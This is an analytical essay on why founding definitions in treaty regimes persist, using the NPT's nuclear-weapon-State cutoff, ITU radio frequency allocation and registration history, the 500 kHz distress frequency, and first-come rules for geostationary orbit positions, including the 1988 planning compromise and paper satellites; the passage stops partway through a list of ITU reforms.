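# How Founding Definitions in Technology Treaty Regimes Become Entrenched

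## What a founding definition is and how a treaty can be changed

A *founding definition* is a definition, threshold or rule about which countries belong to which group that governments set when they first regulate a technology together, and that determines who has which rights and duties. It is part of a *regime*, meaning the treaties, organisations and settled practices that together govern one subject, such as radio or nuclear weapons. Some founding definitions last decades longer than the circumstances that produced them.

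Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China meets this definition because it exploded its first device in 1964, but India does not because it exploded its first in 1974. India has never joined the treaty and could do so only as a non-nuclear-weapon State. It would have to give up its weapons and place all its peaceful nuclear activities under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. Because the cutoff date has passed, India could qualify as a nuclear-weapon State only if the rule changed.

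### Three kinds of founding choice

Founders may define a term or leave it undefined, and either choice has consequences. The NPT defines "nuclear-weapon State" exactly but does not define "nuclear weapon", the term on which every obligation in the treaty depends. Founders may also set a numerical threshold, such as a limit on the strength of a satellite's signal at the ground, or create a membership category, a class of states or firms with rights that others lack.

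These kinds overlap (the NPT's category depends on a number, the date), but they adapt to change differently. Officials and lawyers can reinterpret a loosely worded term to cover new facts without amending the text, but they can't read a limit of 100 as 50, so someone has to openly propose a new figure when technology changes. Numbers are easier to bargain over, though, because there is usually a value halfway between two demands.

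Categories leave less room for compromise. In 1926 the League of Nations planned to give Germany a permanent seat on its Council, and Brazil and Spain demanded the same. As Lipscy recounts in *Renegotiating the World Order*, the permanent members refused and instead offered "semi-permanent" seats, which depended on election by the Assembly. Both countries turned the offer down. Spain later changed its mind and stayed in the League, but Brazil left and never returned.

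### The default rule for changing a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 27 January 1980, contains the general law on changing treaties. Under the default rules in Articles 39 to 41, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Anyone who proposes to amend it for all the parties must notify every one of them, and each has the right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. The amending agreement does not bind a party that does not accept it.

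Suppose ten states have agreed on a limit of 100 for some emission, and seven of them later amend it to 50. Two versions of the treaty are then in force. The limit of 50 applies among the seven, while the limit of 100 still applies between any of them and any of the three holdouts. Unless it expresses a different intention, a state that joins later becomes a party to the amended treaty, and also counts as a party to the original treaty in its relations with the three holdouts.

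By default, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. This is untidy but workable for an emission limit. It works much less well where everyone shares one resource, since a radio transmitter cannot follow two frequency plans at once. The result is stranger still for a membership category. If some NPT parties moved the cut-off date for nuclear-weapon status to 1975 and India then joined, India would be a nuclear-weapon State towards the parties that had accepted the change and a non-nuclear-weapon State towards the rest.

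These rules apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and treaties often do. Under Article VIII of the NPT, an amendment must be approved by a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon State in the treaty and every other party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. The same combination of states must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and even then it binds only the parties that have ratified it. Any one of the nuclear-weapon States or Board members in the treaty can therefore block an amendment for everyone.

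A state also usually cannot escape a treaty by arguing that the world has changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows that argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Even then, a state can use the argument only to leave or suspend the treaty, not to improve a definition in it.

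### Five routes of revision

*Amendment*, a formal change to a treaty's text, is the route just described, and it normally binds only the states that accept it.

An *adjustment* is a change to a number or a list under a simplified procedure that the treaty itself provides. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has such a procedure, so its parties can make adjustments without a new round of ratifications. A treaty has this kind of procedure only if its founders expected a figure to go out of date and wrote the procedure in.

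*Reinterpretation* gives an unchanged text a new meaning through practice, declarations or national law. The Vienna Convention allows some of this. Under Article 31, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties". In December 2018 the UN General Assembly, in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, took note of conclusions on how to apply these rules and commended them to governments. The legal test is demanding, but in practice a handful of states can pass national laws based on their own reading and act on it for years, whether or not the other parties have ever agreed. Reinterpretation can change the meaning of a vague term but not of a calendar date.

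An *exception* leaves a rule unchanged but exempts a particular state or use from it. Similarly, Article 41 allows two or more parties to modify a treaty between themselves alone. Unless the treaty provides for such agreements, they must not affect the other parties' rights or duties, or change a provision on which the purpose of the whole treaty depends. An exception can help an unpopular rule survive by relieving the pressure to revise it.

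The last route is *exit to a rival arrangement*. An NPT party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events, which it must specify, have jeopardised its supreme interests. Where a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Leaving is useful mainly to a state with an outside option, such as founding or joining a competing body. Even a powerful state may wait a long time for results. Lipscy describes how the United States left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in the 1980s after the organisation refused its proposals on voting. Serious reform came only in 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years.

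### Path dependence, with numbers

How difficult each of these routes is depends partly on what people have built around the existing rule. *Path dependence* is the tendency of an early choice to make later alternatives harder to adopt, so that the order of events affects the outcome. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) recommends this narrow sense over the looser claim that history matters, which is true of nearly everything.

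Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates the idea with railways. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers have preferred something wider. New lines adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, and no railway wanted to convert unless its neighbours did.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, illustrates the mechanism with a numerical example, which Puffert reproduces. People choose one after another between techniques A and B. With no earlier users, A is worth 10 to an adopter and B is worth 4. Every ten users of A add 1 to its value, while every ten users of B would add 3 to B's. The first person picks A. The next person also picks A, because it is now worth slightly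 more and B, which has no users, is still worth 4. Economists call this pattern *increasing returns* because each new user raises the value of the existing choice.

| Earlier users, all of A | Value of A to the next user | Loss from choosing B alone | Value of B if those users had chosen B | Users B would need before the next person preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | more than 20 |
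| 30 | 13 | 9 | 13 | more than 30 |
| 60 | 16 | 12 | 22 | more than 40 |
| 90 | 19 | 15 | 31 | more than 50 |

The last two columns follow from Arthur's payoffs. After ninety choices, the total payoff would have been higher if everyone had picked B, although the first thirty people would have got less. But one person switching to B alone would now lose 15, whereas the first person would have lost 6 by choosing it. The number of people who would have to switch together has also grown, from just over twenty to just over fifty. The users of a treaty rule are the states that have bought equipment, passed laws or trained inspectors on the basis of it.

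In a second version, which Arthur had already set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), half of the people initially prefer A and half prefer B. With Puffert's payoffs, once A leads by more than twenty users, the people who prefer B also choose A. The number of states that apply a rule is therefore a poor guide to how many of them prefer it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people who can see ahead and coordinate will not stay stuck with an inferior choice unless switching is more trouble than it is worth. This objection looks stronger for treaties than for typewriters or railways, because states are few, meet regularly and can compensate one another. Puffert replies that people usually have poor foresight when they make the choice, and that much of the interest lies in who wins and loses, whatever the overall efficiency. The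 second point matters more for founding definitions, because a category that gives a few states a privileged status may be neither efficient nor inefficient, and those states have little reason to trade that status away.

Page (2005) argues in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. Constraints can also produce it. An early choice that uses up something scarce, such as an orbital position, rules out later alternatives whether or not anyone benefits from others making the same choice.

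### When a rule counts as entrenched

A founding definition is *entrenched* if it is still in force, and hard to change, although many members want it changed or the conditions that led to it have gone. An old definition is not necessarily entrenched. In *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, Collier and Munck (2017) distinguish an arrangement that perpetuates itself from one that lasts because of what the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called a "constant cause". For example, miners and oil workers in isolated Latin American export zones went on strike frequently for decades. This may be partly because of how governments first dealt with the unions, and partly because the zones still existed, which would be a constant cause. Similarly, if most members of a regime would write the same rule again tomorrow, their continuing support explains why it lasts, and the rule need not be called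 entrenched.

So a claim of entrenchment needs evidence that members were dissatisfied with the definition or that it had become obsolete, and that a barrier stopped it from being changed. Evidence of dissatisfaction or obsolescence includes failed proposals, recorded objections, exceptions that members have had to build around the text, and the disappearance of the equipment or rivalry that the rule was meant for.

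A formal decision to keep a treaty can be a poor guide to what its parties think of its definitions. When the NPT parties extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May 1995, their decision was good evidence that they wanted the treaty but weak evidence of what they thought of the 1967 date. Article X let them choose between an indefinite extension and one or more fixed periods, and the date would have stayed the same either way.

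The barrier to change may exist from the start or develop over time. In DiMaggio's interview *Democracy's Long Game*, the sociologist Paul Starr distinguishes rules that people deliberately make hard to reverse, for instance by writing them into a constitution, from policies such as US Social Security, which became hard to reverse because of the support they generated. The NPT's amendment clause is an example of the first kind, and the railway gauge is an example of the second. Starr also points out that entrenched arrangements don't necessarily last forever, and that a legal arrangement can look entrenched merely because no determined opponent has attacked it yet. It is therefore hard to tell whether a founding definition is entrenched if nobody has seriously tried to change it.

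### The choice of cases

Radio frequencies, satellite orbits, nuclear weapons, outer space and internet naming are familiar examples partly because their founding rules became hard to change, which makes them a biased sample. Anyone who looked only at them could easily mistake features they share, such as a veto or heavy early investment, for causes, though regimes that changed easily may have had those features too. Academic work on turning points in politics has the same difficulty. It excludes by definition any episode that left nothing lasting, or in Collier and Munck's phrase, "no legacy, no critical juncture." Arthur noticed the reverse problem with technologies, where a losing convention can disappear. Some old clocks, such as the one of 1433 in Florence cathedral, had hands that turned anticlockwise, but that convention was gone after about 1550.

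The comparison therefore includes Intelsat, which a group of states created in 1964 to run a shared satellite system, and the Montreal Protocol, because both regimes revised their founding rules. Two cases are too few to show how often founding rules change, but they allow a minimum test of any theory of institutional change, which is whether a feature that seems to explain rigidity elsewhere was also present where members changed the rules.

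Artificial intelligence is a different case because its legal definitions are recent. In 2017, contributors to the symposium that Collier and Munck edited still disagreed about whether Latin America's market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s had left a lasting legacy. For AI, a few years of history can show which barriers to revision already exist, but not yet whether they will last.

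## Radio frequencies: the allocation table and the rights of early users

Guglielmo Marconi filed the first patent for wireless telegraphy in 1896, and by 1903 nine powers were meeting in Berlin to draft common rules for radio. They had reason to hurry because radio waves cross borders and two transmitters on the same frequency can drown each other out. Those rules grew into the Radio Regulations, a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

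Usable radio frequencies run from about 20 kilohertz (kHz) to perhaps 300 gigahertz. Aitken (1994), in *Allocating the Spectrum*, pointed out that they are scarce partly because physics and the state of equipment limit how much spectrum is usable, and partly because of human institutions. At a price of zero there isn't enough spectrum to satisfy everyone, so someone has to ration it through a market or an official scheme. Governments chose an official scheme, and much of the rationing under it has depended on who arrived first.

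### Allocation, allotment and assignment

A frequency can pass through three steps before anyone transmits on it. In an *allocation*, ITU's members reserve a band of frequencies for one or more types of service, such as broadcasting or radio between ships and the shore. The Table of Frequency Allocations in Article 5 of the Regulations lists these allocations. In an *allotment*, a conference adopts a plan that divides a band's channels among countries or areas. In an *assignment*, a national authority authorises a station to use a particular frequency.

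After the Second World War, a 1947 conference allocated radio bands to aircraft, a 1951 conference allotted the frequencies in those bands to areas and countries, and national authorities then assigned frequencies to their own ground stations. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Implementation of the Decisions of the Atlantic City Telecommunication Conferences of 1947* (1952) records a Soviet-bloc objection to the allotment. Half of the frequencies went to "major world air routes", which in practice meant the airlines of a few countries.

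In most bands, which have no allotment plan, each government picks frequencies for its stations within the limits of the allocation table and notifies the ITU. The order in which the notices arrive matters.

### Berlin, 1906, and Washington, 1927

The dispute in Berlin arose because Marconi's operators refused to exchange messages with stations that used a competitor's equipment. Most of the other powers wanted to break the monopoly this was creating. Britain and Italy declined to sign in 1903, but 27 states signed a full convention in 1906. According to Everton's thesis *International Management of the Radio Spectrum* (1991), which is critical of the large powers, the convention reserved some frequencies for ships and coast stations and others for non-public use, mainly military. Governments also had to send details of their stations to the telegraph union's bureau in Berne. Each state had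 one vote, but an imperial power could have up to five more for its colonies.

The Washington conference of 1927 produced the first table that divided the spectrum by service. Its nine services included fixed links between two points, mobile stations, broadcasting and amateurs. Seven countries had proposed widely differing tables, and the final version was almost identical to the American delegation's draft, which closely resembled the proposal of the private radio companies. The table was only a guide until 1932, when a conference in Madrid made it compulsory. A government could still put a station outside its proper band if the station caused no harmful interference abroad, but the station had no protection against those that later began using the band as the table allowed.

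Under the Washington rules, governments were also to avoid interfering with stations already on the bureau's list. Delegates could not agree whether this amounted to a legal right of priority. In 1920 the United States had favoured distributing frequencies by plan, as France did, but American commercial users had since persuaded it to prefer first come, first served. Even so, it opposed any clear statement that early users had such a right.

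### Atlantic City, 1947: regions and registration

By 1945 early use had left frequencies very unevenly distributed. In testimony that Everton cites, the US Navy's director of communications divided the usable spectrum into 3,200 standard channels, compared with an estimated need for 5,337. The United States claimed 1,699 of the 3,200 channels, including 911 of the 1,200 between 4 and 10 megahertz (MHz), where nearly three quarters of the world's assignments were.

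ITU's members rewrote the table in Atlantic City in 1947, in a treaty Britain published as ITU's *International Radio Regulations* (1948). The new table divided the world into three regions, which could have different allocations in the same band. Region 1 is Europe, Africa, the former Soviet Union, Mongolia and the Middle East west of the Persian Gulf. Region 2 is the Americas and Greenland, and Region 3 is most of the rest of Asia and Oceania.

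The conference also created the International Frequency Registration Board, whose eleven members were to act as "custodians of an international public trust" and take no instructions from governments. The Board was to decide which stations could claim protection from *harmful interference*, which the Radio Regulations define as interference that endangers radionavigation or another safety service, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a radio service operating in accordance with the Regulations.

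A government that wanted protection for a station sent the Board a notice with its frequency, location and technical details. The Board checked that the frequency was in the right band for the service, and then whether the station would probably cause harmful interference to stations already on record. If the notice passed, the Board entered a date in the register's Registration Column, and from then on the station had a right to international protection. If it failed and the government insisted on using the frequency anyway, the Board entered it in the Notification Column, which gave no such right. The entries are now in the Master International Frequency Register, which replaced an earlier record on 1 May 1961, according to ITU's *Administrative Radio Conference (Geneva, 1959)*.

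Suppose country A notified a radio link in 1955, and its neighbour B, independent since 1960, notifies one on the same frequency in 1965. The Board checks A's notice against an almost empty band. It checks B's notice against A's entry, so B has to cut its power, turn its antenna or look for another frequency. The Board does not consider how much either country needs the frequency. Each new entry also makes the next one harder to fit in.

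The notification date does not give a station ownership of its frequency, however. Everton, following the lawyer David Leive, found no definitive rule for cases where two stations, both in the correct band, interfere with each other. A committee in 1932 thought that a court would have to weigh that date alongside the date the station began working, its power and the importance of its service. By 1991 no state had taken such a dispute to binding arbitration. Governments usually negotiate directly, which favors powerful ones. In 1969 the United States made 1,019 complaints of foreign interference and reported that 981 of them appeared to have been resolved that year. Everton argues that small countries do much worse, but these figures cover only the United States, so they cannot show that.

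### The attempt to replace the inherited list

Delegates at Atlantic City did not want to keep the old register, known as the "Berne list". Governments had been adding to it for decades, and it included frequencies that nobody had ever used. The new table had also moved services between bands, so many stations were now in the wrong one. The conference therefore set up a Provisional Frequency Board, with the registration board's eleven members and a representative of each country, to compile a new list of all stations below 27.5 MHz on engineering principles.

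The Board began work in Geneva on 15 January 1948. Governments submitted their requirements by 20 April, and the Board tried to fit them all in by merging some and packing others closer together. *The forthcoming Extraordinary Administrative Radio Conference* (Richard, 1951), an article in ITU's journal, reports that the Board produced plans for 22 of the 32 bands allocated wholly or partly to fixed links. Some of these plans needed up to 60% more spectrum than existed, equivalent to assigning 160 channels in a band with room for 100. Governments still criticised about 1,600 of the assignments, and later requests called for another 7,000 frequencies.

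The national delegations went home at the end of February 1950. In July the UN's Economic and Social Council warned that failure would disrupt aviation, shipping and broadcasting. At the end of that month, the United States proposed by telegram to postpone indefinitely the conference that was due to approve the list. Of the 60 governments that replied, 56 favoured postponement and one opposed it.

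Several things had gone wrong. Governments decided for themselves how much to ask for, and one that asked modestly would have received less. The United States and the Soviet Union accused each other of exaggerating. Governments also had no agreed baseline. The American delegation wanted to distribute frequencies by present need, not by "notifications made years ago when there were enough frequencies for all." The Soviet Union insisted on the old notifications and eventually boycotted the work. Each position suited its country because, according to Everton, the Soviet Union had gone on registering new frequencies during the war and the United States had not.

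No one could quickly remove the entries that existed only on paper, either. Richard estimated that finding them would take several years of monitoring, because a few months' data would cover only a fraction of the solar cycle, which changes which short-wave frequencies work over long distances. He also asked whether old notifications in bands that stations had to leave should lapse or keep their seniority, but had no answer.

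The conference that finally met in Geneva from August to December 1951 settled for less. It adopted plans or lists for most services below about 4 MHz, and for ships and aircraft above that, with room for some 80,000 assignments. It adopted none for long-distance fixed links and short-wave broadcasting, and left those stations to move gradually into their new bands. Of the 76 delegations, 63 signed the agreement. The nine Soviet-bloc delegations rejected it and, according to the UN Economic and Social Council, declared that they would keep to the Berne list and its original notification dates. The conference also dissolved the Provisional Frequency Board.

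The Cold War seems to be only part of the explanation. The Korean War had begun a month before the American telegram, but the other 67 delegations could not agree on a plan for short-wave fixed links either. Signals below 4 MHz usually travel shorter distances, so each region could plan for itself. Short waves reach around the world, so every country was a party to every bargain, and there were too many requests for the available frequencies.

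The registration board outlived the list it was meant to administer. In 1965 the United States and other large powers proposed abolishing it. Everton says they complained that the board had failed to produce an engineered list, whereas Lyall (1992), in *The International Frequency Registration Board*, says they argued that its compiling work was done and clerks could handle the rest. Developing countries saved the board because they valued its impartial advice, though it shrank from eleven members to five. Conferences in 1984 and 1987 again tried and failed to plan short-wave broadcasting. Since the late 1990s broadcasters have instead coordinated their schedules each season.

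### The distress frequency at 500 kHz

The history of 500 kHz shows both how firmly a choice can take hold and how governments can undo it. The 1906 convention authorised wavelengths of 300 and 600 metres for public messages between ships and coast stations, and adopted SOS as the distress signal. The 600-metre wavelength corresponds to 500 kHz. A conference in London in 1912, soon after the *Titanic* sank, required ship stations to be able to use both wavelengths, and the 1927 Washington conference made 500 kHz the international calling and distress frequency.

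The distress frequency's value came from the number of people listening. A ship that moved its distress calls to a technically better frequency would have had no one listening, much like the lone switcher in Arthur's example. The radio rules also protected the frequency by keeping a guard band on either side clear of other signals and requiring ships and coast stations to fall silent for three minutes twice an hour to listen for weak calls. Shipping law required many vessels to carry the equipment and a trained Morse operator.

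The replacement came through a different treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, whose parties agreed in 1988 to introduce the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System. The system combines satellites and satellite-tracked emergency beacons with automatic digital calling on other radio frequencies. Ships phased it in from 1 February 1992 to 1 February 1999, when it became compulsory for passenger ships and for cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage and above on international voyages.

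This change was possible because the old and new systems ran side by side for seven years, so no ship had to switch to a system that others were not yet listening on. It also depended on the maritime treaty, which lets technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough parties object, so governments did not have to wait for each other's ratifications. The ITU could have cleared a new frequency on its own, but it could not have made shipowners buy the equipment.

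Satellites and digital calling ended the use of Morse on 500 kHz, but the table still allocates the band around it to maritime radio. ITU has recommended a digital system for broadcasting safety information in that band.

### How a conference changes the table

ITU revises the Radio Regulations at a World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC), usually every three or four years. *World Radiocommunication Conference 12* (El-Moghazi, Whalley and Irvine, 2012) describes the process. Each conference sets the agenda for the next one. Between conferences, ITU study groups examine whether services can share a band, and companies do much of this technical work. Regional groups of states also prepare common proposals. About 3,000 people attended the 2012 conference. Each state has one vote, and companies cannot vote. Delegations trade support across issues, and a state that still objects can record a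 reservation.

ITU's *World Administrative Radio Conference (Geneva, 1979)* reports that members submitted about 15,000 proposals to that conference, 12,000 of them on allocations. Members rarely have to remove one service to make room for another, because the table offers less disruptive options. Services can share a band with equal "primary" status. A newcomer can also enter as "secondary", meaning it must not cause harmful interference to primary stations and cannot claim protection from interference they cause. A footnote can add a service in named countries only, or attach a condition. A new allocation can also start years after the decision, giving existing users time to move.

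Under pressure from African and Arab states, the 2012 World Radiocommunication Conference gave mobile services equal primary status with television broadcasting between 694 and 790 MHz in Region 1. The change took effect only after the 2015 conference, which settled the technical conditions.

Incumbents still have an advantage. *Wireless Infrastructure*, a chapter on the politics of mobile spectrum, argues that ITU's need for unanimity strengthens vetoes and favours the status quo. These conferences seek unanimity by habit, but the law does not require it, as the majority vote that settled the 1951 agenda showed. However, a majority cannot make dissenters move their transmitters, so delegations prefer a result that nearly everyone will apply. The chapter gives the example of third-generation mobile service, for which planners in the 1980s wanted one worldwide band, but governments ended up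 with several approved bands to choose from.

### Why the services and regions stay

The 1947 Regulations defined the fixed service as radio between specified fixed points, the mobile service as radio involving mobile stations, and broadcasting as transmissions for direct reception by the public. Today's definitions are almost the same, although one network can now connect a house, a moving phone and a television. A 1995 conference recommended allocating bands to the most broadly defined services possible. European states pressed for a more flexible framework in 2003, and the issue stayed on the agenda until 2012, when a conference left the framework unchanged. The definitions of fixed and mobile stations came up again in 2015 but did not change.

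El-Moghazi and colleagues attribute the 2012 outcome partly to governments' wish to keep control. Flexible categories go together with letting licence holders trade spectrum or change its use, which weakens state control. The scale of the change also matters. Moving mobile phones into one television band affects the users of that band, whom a conference can compensate with time or another frequency. Merging the fixed and mobile services would affect every band where their status differs, along with the footnotes, sharing limits and registrations that depend on the distinction. National law also builds on these categories. For example, Moldova's *National Table of Frequency Allocations* (2025), the basic rules for radio from the telecoms regulator ANRCETI, follows Article 5 and reproduces about fifty pages of its footnotes.

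Continuing support may be enough to explain why the service categories have lasted, so their survival is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it may seem. In 2012 regional groups from Asia and the Pacific, the Arab states, the former Soviet Union and the Americas all argued that the existing system was flexible enough, and studies for that year's conference found that fixed and mobile services already shared most of their allocations. The advantage of early registration has met more opposition. Engineers tried to remove it in 1948, and developing countries have repeatedly attacked it since, most fiercely over satellite orbits.

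The regions survive partly because countries can opt out of their effects one band at a time. In 2023 the conference in Dubai identified the frequencies from 6,425 to 7,125 MHz for mobile broadband across Region 1. A footnote naming Brazil and Mexico, which are in Region 2, let them join for most of that band without changing regions.

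## Satellite positions in geostationary orbit: first come, first served

In the 1960s governments extended the registration of radio stations to satellites, including those in geostationary orbit, a ring about 35,800 km above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over one point on the ground and a fixed dish can stay pointed at it. Few governments could launch anything that far when they made this change.

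### Why positions are scarce

Operators usually keep a geostationary satellite within about a tenth of a degree of its assigned position. Roberts calculates in *A Lost Connection* that the orbit could therefore hold at most 1,800 satellites without a risk of collision.

Interference reduces that number sharply, because a dish pointed at one satellite also picks up signals on the same frequencies from its neighbours. Staple (1986) notes in *The New World Satellite Order* that American domestic satellites needed 3° or 4° of separation in the 1970s and that better engineering later cut this to 2°. The whole ring has room for 90 satellites in one band at 4° and 180 at 2°. Satellites can sit closer together if they serve widely separated parts of the world.

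Some positions are also much more useful than others. Only a short stretch of the ring has a view of both North America and Europe. Among frequency bands, the C band, at roughly 4 and 6 gigahertz (GHz), came into use first and has the cheapest equipment. As it filled, operators moved up to the Ku band, at about 11 to 14 GHz, and then to the still higher Ka band.

### How a satellite joins the queue

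A 1963 conference required governments to coordinate planned geostationary satellites with other users, and a 1971 conference required them to publish their plans in advance. A ground station's seniority usually began around the time it started working, but under these rules a satellite's seniority dates from when the ITU receives a complete request for coordination, which can be years before launch. Investors needed this protection, since few would pay for a satellite if someone else could take its position while it was being built. But it also allowed a government to hold a position just by filing a document.

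Only governments can file, so companies apply through their national regulator. Suppose country A has filed for 100° east but launched nothing, and two years later country B wants 101° east in the same band.

1. **Request and advance publication.** B sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau the satellite's position, frequencies, power and coverage. The Bureau checks them against the allocation table, identifies the earlier filings that B might affect, and publishes the result. B once had to send a general description first, but since a 2015 reform the Bureau has taken this from the request.
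2. **Comments.** Other governments have four months to object or to ask for a place in the negotiations.
3. **Coordination.** B negotiates with A, and may have to move its satellite, lower its power or give up some frequencies. The rules tell both sides to make every effort to agree, but it is B that needs the agreement.
4. **Notification and recording.** B sends the final details, and the Bureau enters them in the Master International Frequency Register. Later filers must then take B's satellite into account. If A refuses to agree, B can still obtain an entry if harmful interference is unlikely, or if B undertakes to eliminate any that occurs.
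5. **Bringing into use.** B has seven years from the date of its filing to station a working satellite at 101° east, and must keep it there for 90 days in a row. Otherwise the Bureau cancels the filing.

These steps follow ITU's account of the rules and the time limits in Karina (2024), *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination*. As with ground stations, need is not a factor. According to Via Satellite's *Navigating International Radio Regulations* (2004), the Bureau accepts any filing that meets minimal requirements, and a government may submit as many as it wants.

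The 1971 conference resolved that registration should give no country permanent priority. In practice, an operator can replace an old satellite with a new one under the same registration, and so keep a position for decades.

### The developing countries' objection

In 1973 ITU's members wrote into their convention that countries should have "equitable access" to the orbit and its frequencies. Hart (1980), in *World Administrative Radio Conference*, reports that they also voted 65 to 43 to add the word "equitable" to the registration board's duties but did not define it. A delegate from the Ivory Coast had warned that otherwise "first-come rich countries would monopolize the best services".

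Incumbents did not always follow the procedure. Staple cites a 1983 report in the trade magazine *Broadcasting* that the United States had apparently notified only a few of its satellites before launching them. The US government adopted formal rules that year requiring companies to supply the necessary information.

Several equatorial countries took a more radical position. On 3 December 1976, representatives of Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire signed the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), usually called the Bogotá Declaration. Brazil signed as an observer. They claimed sovereignty over the segments of the orbit above their territory, and argued as follows:

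- The orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, so it is a natural resource of the countries beneath it and not part of outer space.
- The United Nations recognises each state's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources.
- The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids national appropriation of outer space, but does not define where outer space begins, so the ban does not cover the orbit.
- The countries already using the orbit had in effect divided it among themselves through technology.

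A satellite would therefore need permission from the country below it, and existing satellites would have no right to stay. The segments above the high seas would belong to all mankind.

The first argument is weak, because every Earth orbit depends on the planet's gravity, including those that pass over other states. The last one describes existing practice fairly well but does not explain why equatorial countries should benefit more than other latecomers such as Bolivia or Nepal. The equatorial states entered a reservation at the 1977 broadcasting conference described below, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. Colombia was still making declarations on the subject at a 2015 conference, where seventeen states, including the United States, Germany and Japan, replied that they could not recognise such claims, according to ITU's record.

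### Do latecomers pay more?

In *Latecomer Cost Handicap*, the economist Harvey Levin examined the complaint as a question of cost. He argued that a latecomer could either pay to work around the incumbents in the crowded C band or move to a higher band with more room, such as the Ku band. Rain weakens Ku-band signals, so a satellite needs about six times the power for the same quality and coverage. Levin thought this could raise costs as much as threefold, even with better signal processing. A user who accepted 99.7% reliability instead of 99.9% might only pay double, but many developing countries are in the tropics, where the rain is heaviest.

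The available estimates of how much more Ku-band satellites cost than C-band satellites were inconsistent. Four American Ku-band satellites cost an average of $930,000 a year for each transponder (a relay channel), compared with $386,000 for 25 C-band satellites. Another estimate put the extra cost at 30% at most. Neither comparison separated the effect of the band from differences in the satellites' size and age. Levin had designed statistical tests to do so but had not yet run them.

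Levin also recognised that latecomers benefit from the pioneers' spending on technology. Intelsat's investment cost per circuit per year fell from $32,500 in 1965 to $662 in 1986. But incumbents also buy the cheaper technology when they replace their satellites, and they keep the better positions, so latecomers remain at a disadvantage.

The United States and other developed countries wanted to keep the existing system rather than adopt *a priori* planning, which would divide positions and frequencies among all countries in advance, whether or not they were ready to use them. Smith (1989), in *International Regulation of Satellite Telecommunications After the Space WARC*, sets out their two main objections, that reserved positions would stand empty for years and that a plan would lock in the technology of the day. The change in spacing supports the second objection, since a plan drawn up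 in the 1970s around 4° of separation would have created 90 positions in a band that could soon hold 180. Smith, who served on the American delegations, adds that satellite operators need stable legal protection for large investments.

Britain also pointed to a 1984 ITU survey in which only India, France and Mexico reported difficulty coordinating new satellites with existing ones. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because countries that could not yet afford a satellite had none to coordinate. India's experience does not clearly support the other side either, because, as Staple notes, most of its problems came from Intelsat's coordination rules, which were stricter than the ITU's.

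### The plans of 1977 and 1988

The first plan covered satellites that broadcast television directly to homes. In 1977 a conference gave each country in Regions 1 and 3 specific channels at an orbital position. In the current version of the plan, most countries in Region 1 have ten channels and most in Region 3 have twelve. The Americas postponed their decision and adopted a more flexible plan in 1983. This planning was fairly easy because direct broadcasting was still experimental and hardly anyone had a satellite to protect.

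Satellites that link fixed ground stations were a different matter, because commercial operators already relied on them. At the general radio conference of 1979, developing countries had a voting majority for the first time. They won Resolution 3, which called a special conference to guarantee all countries equitable access to the orbit but left that conference to decide how. It met in 1985 and 1988.

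The 1988 plan gave every ITU member at least one orbital position, with frequencies it could use whenever it was ready. However, *The Space Warc Concludes* (Smith, 1989) explains that the plan covered only 800 megahertz of spectrum that the 1979 conference had newly allocated to these satellites. In the older bands, which commercial systems used heavily, governments got only improved coordination procedures. Even in the new bands, the conference made special provision for "existing systems", which included any satellite whose advance publication had reached the ITU before 8 August 1985.

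The Soviet Union had supported planning before the 1985 session, but halfway through, it proposed limiting the plan to the new bands. The American delegation believed the Soviet Union was protecting its own satellites while appearing to support developing countries. A majority could have voted for a broader plan, but including the older bands would have been of little use without the agreement of the countries whose satellites already used them.

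The founding rule therefore changed through an exception. Countries without satellites won a real concession, a guaranteed place that no earlier filer could take. But the first-come rule stayed in force where demand was highest, and incumbents did not have to move. This fits the definition of entrenchment, because many members had openly opposed the rule for years and the incumbents' investments limited how far those members could change it. In 2002, Colombia was again proposing changes to how governments obtain positions, according to *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002).

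### Paper satellites

A *paper satellite* is a filing for a satellite that its sponsor has no firm plan to build. The best-known case is Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people. From 1988 it filed for 16 geostationary positions, far more than it could use, planning to lease them to foreign operators. Intelsat objected that this was speculation. Tonga reduced its claim to six positions and leased some of them out. It had worked within the existing rules, and it is one of the few poor countries to have profited from filing first.

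Larger countries filed speculatively too, and the backlog grew until serious applicants had to negotiate with satellites that might never exist. In response, ITU's members made filings more expensive and easier to lose:

- In 1997 a government still had nine years to bring a satellite into use, counting a possible extension, according to ITU. The limit is now seven.
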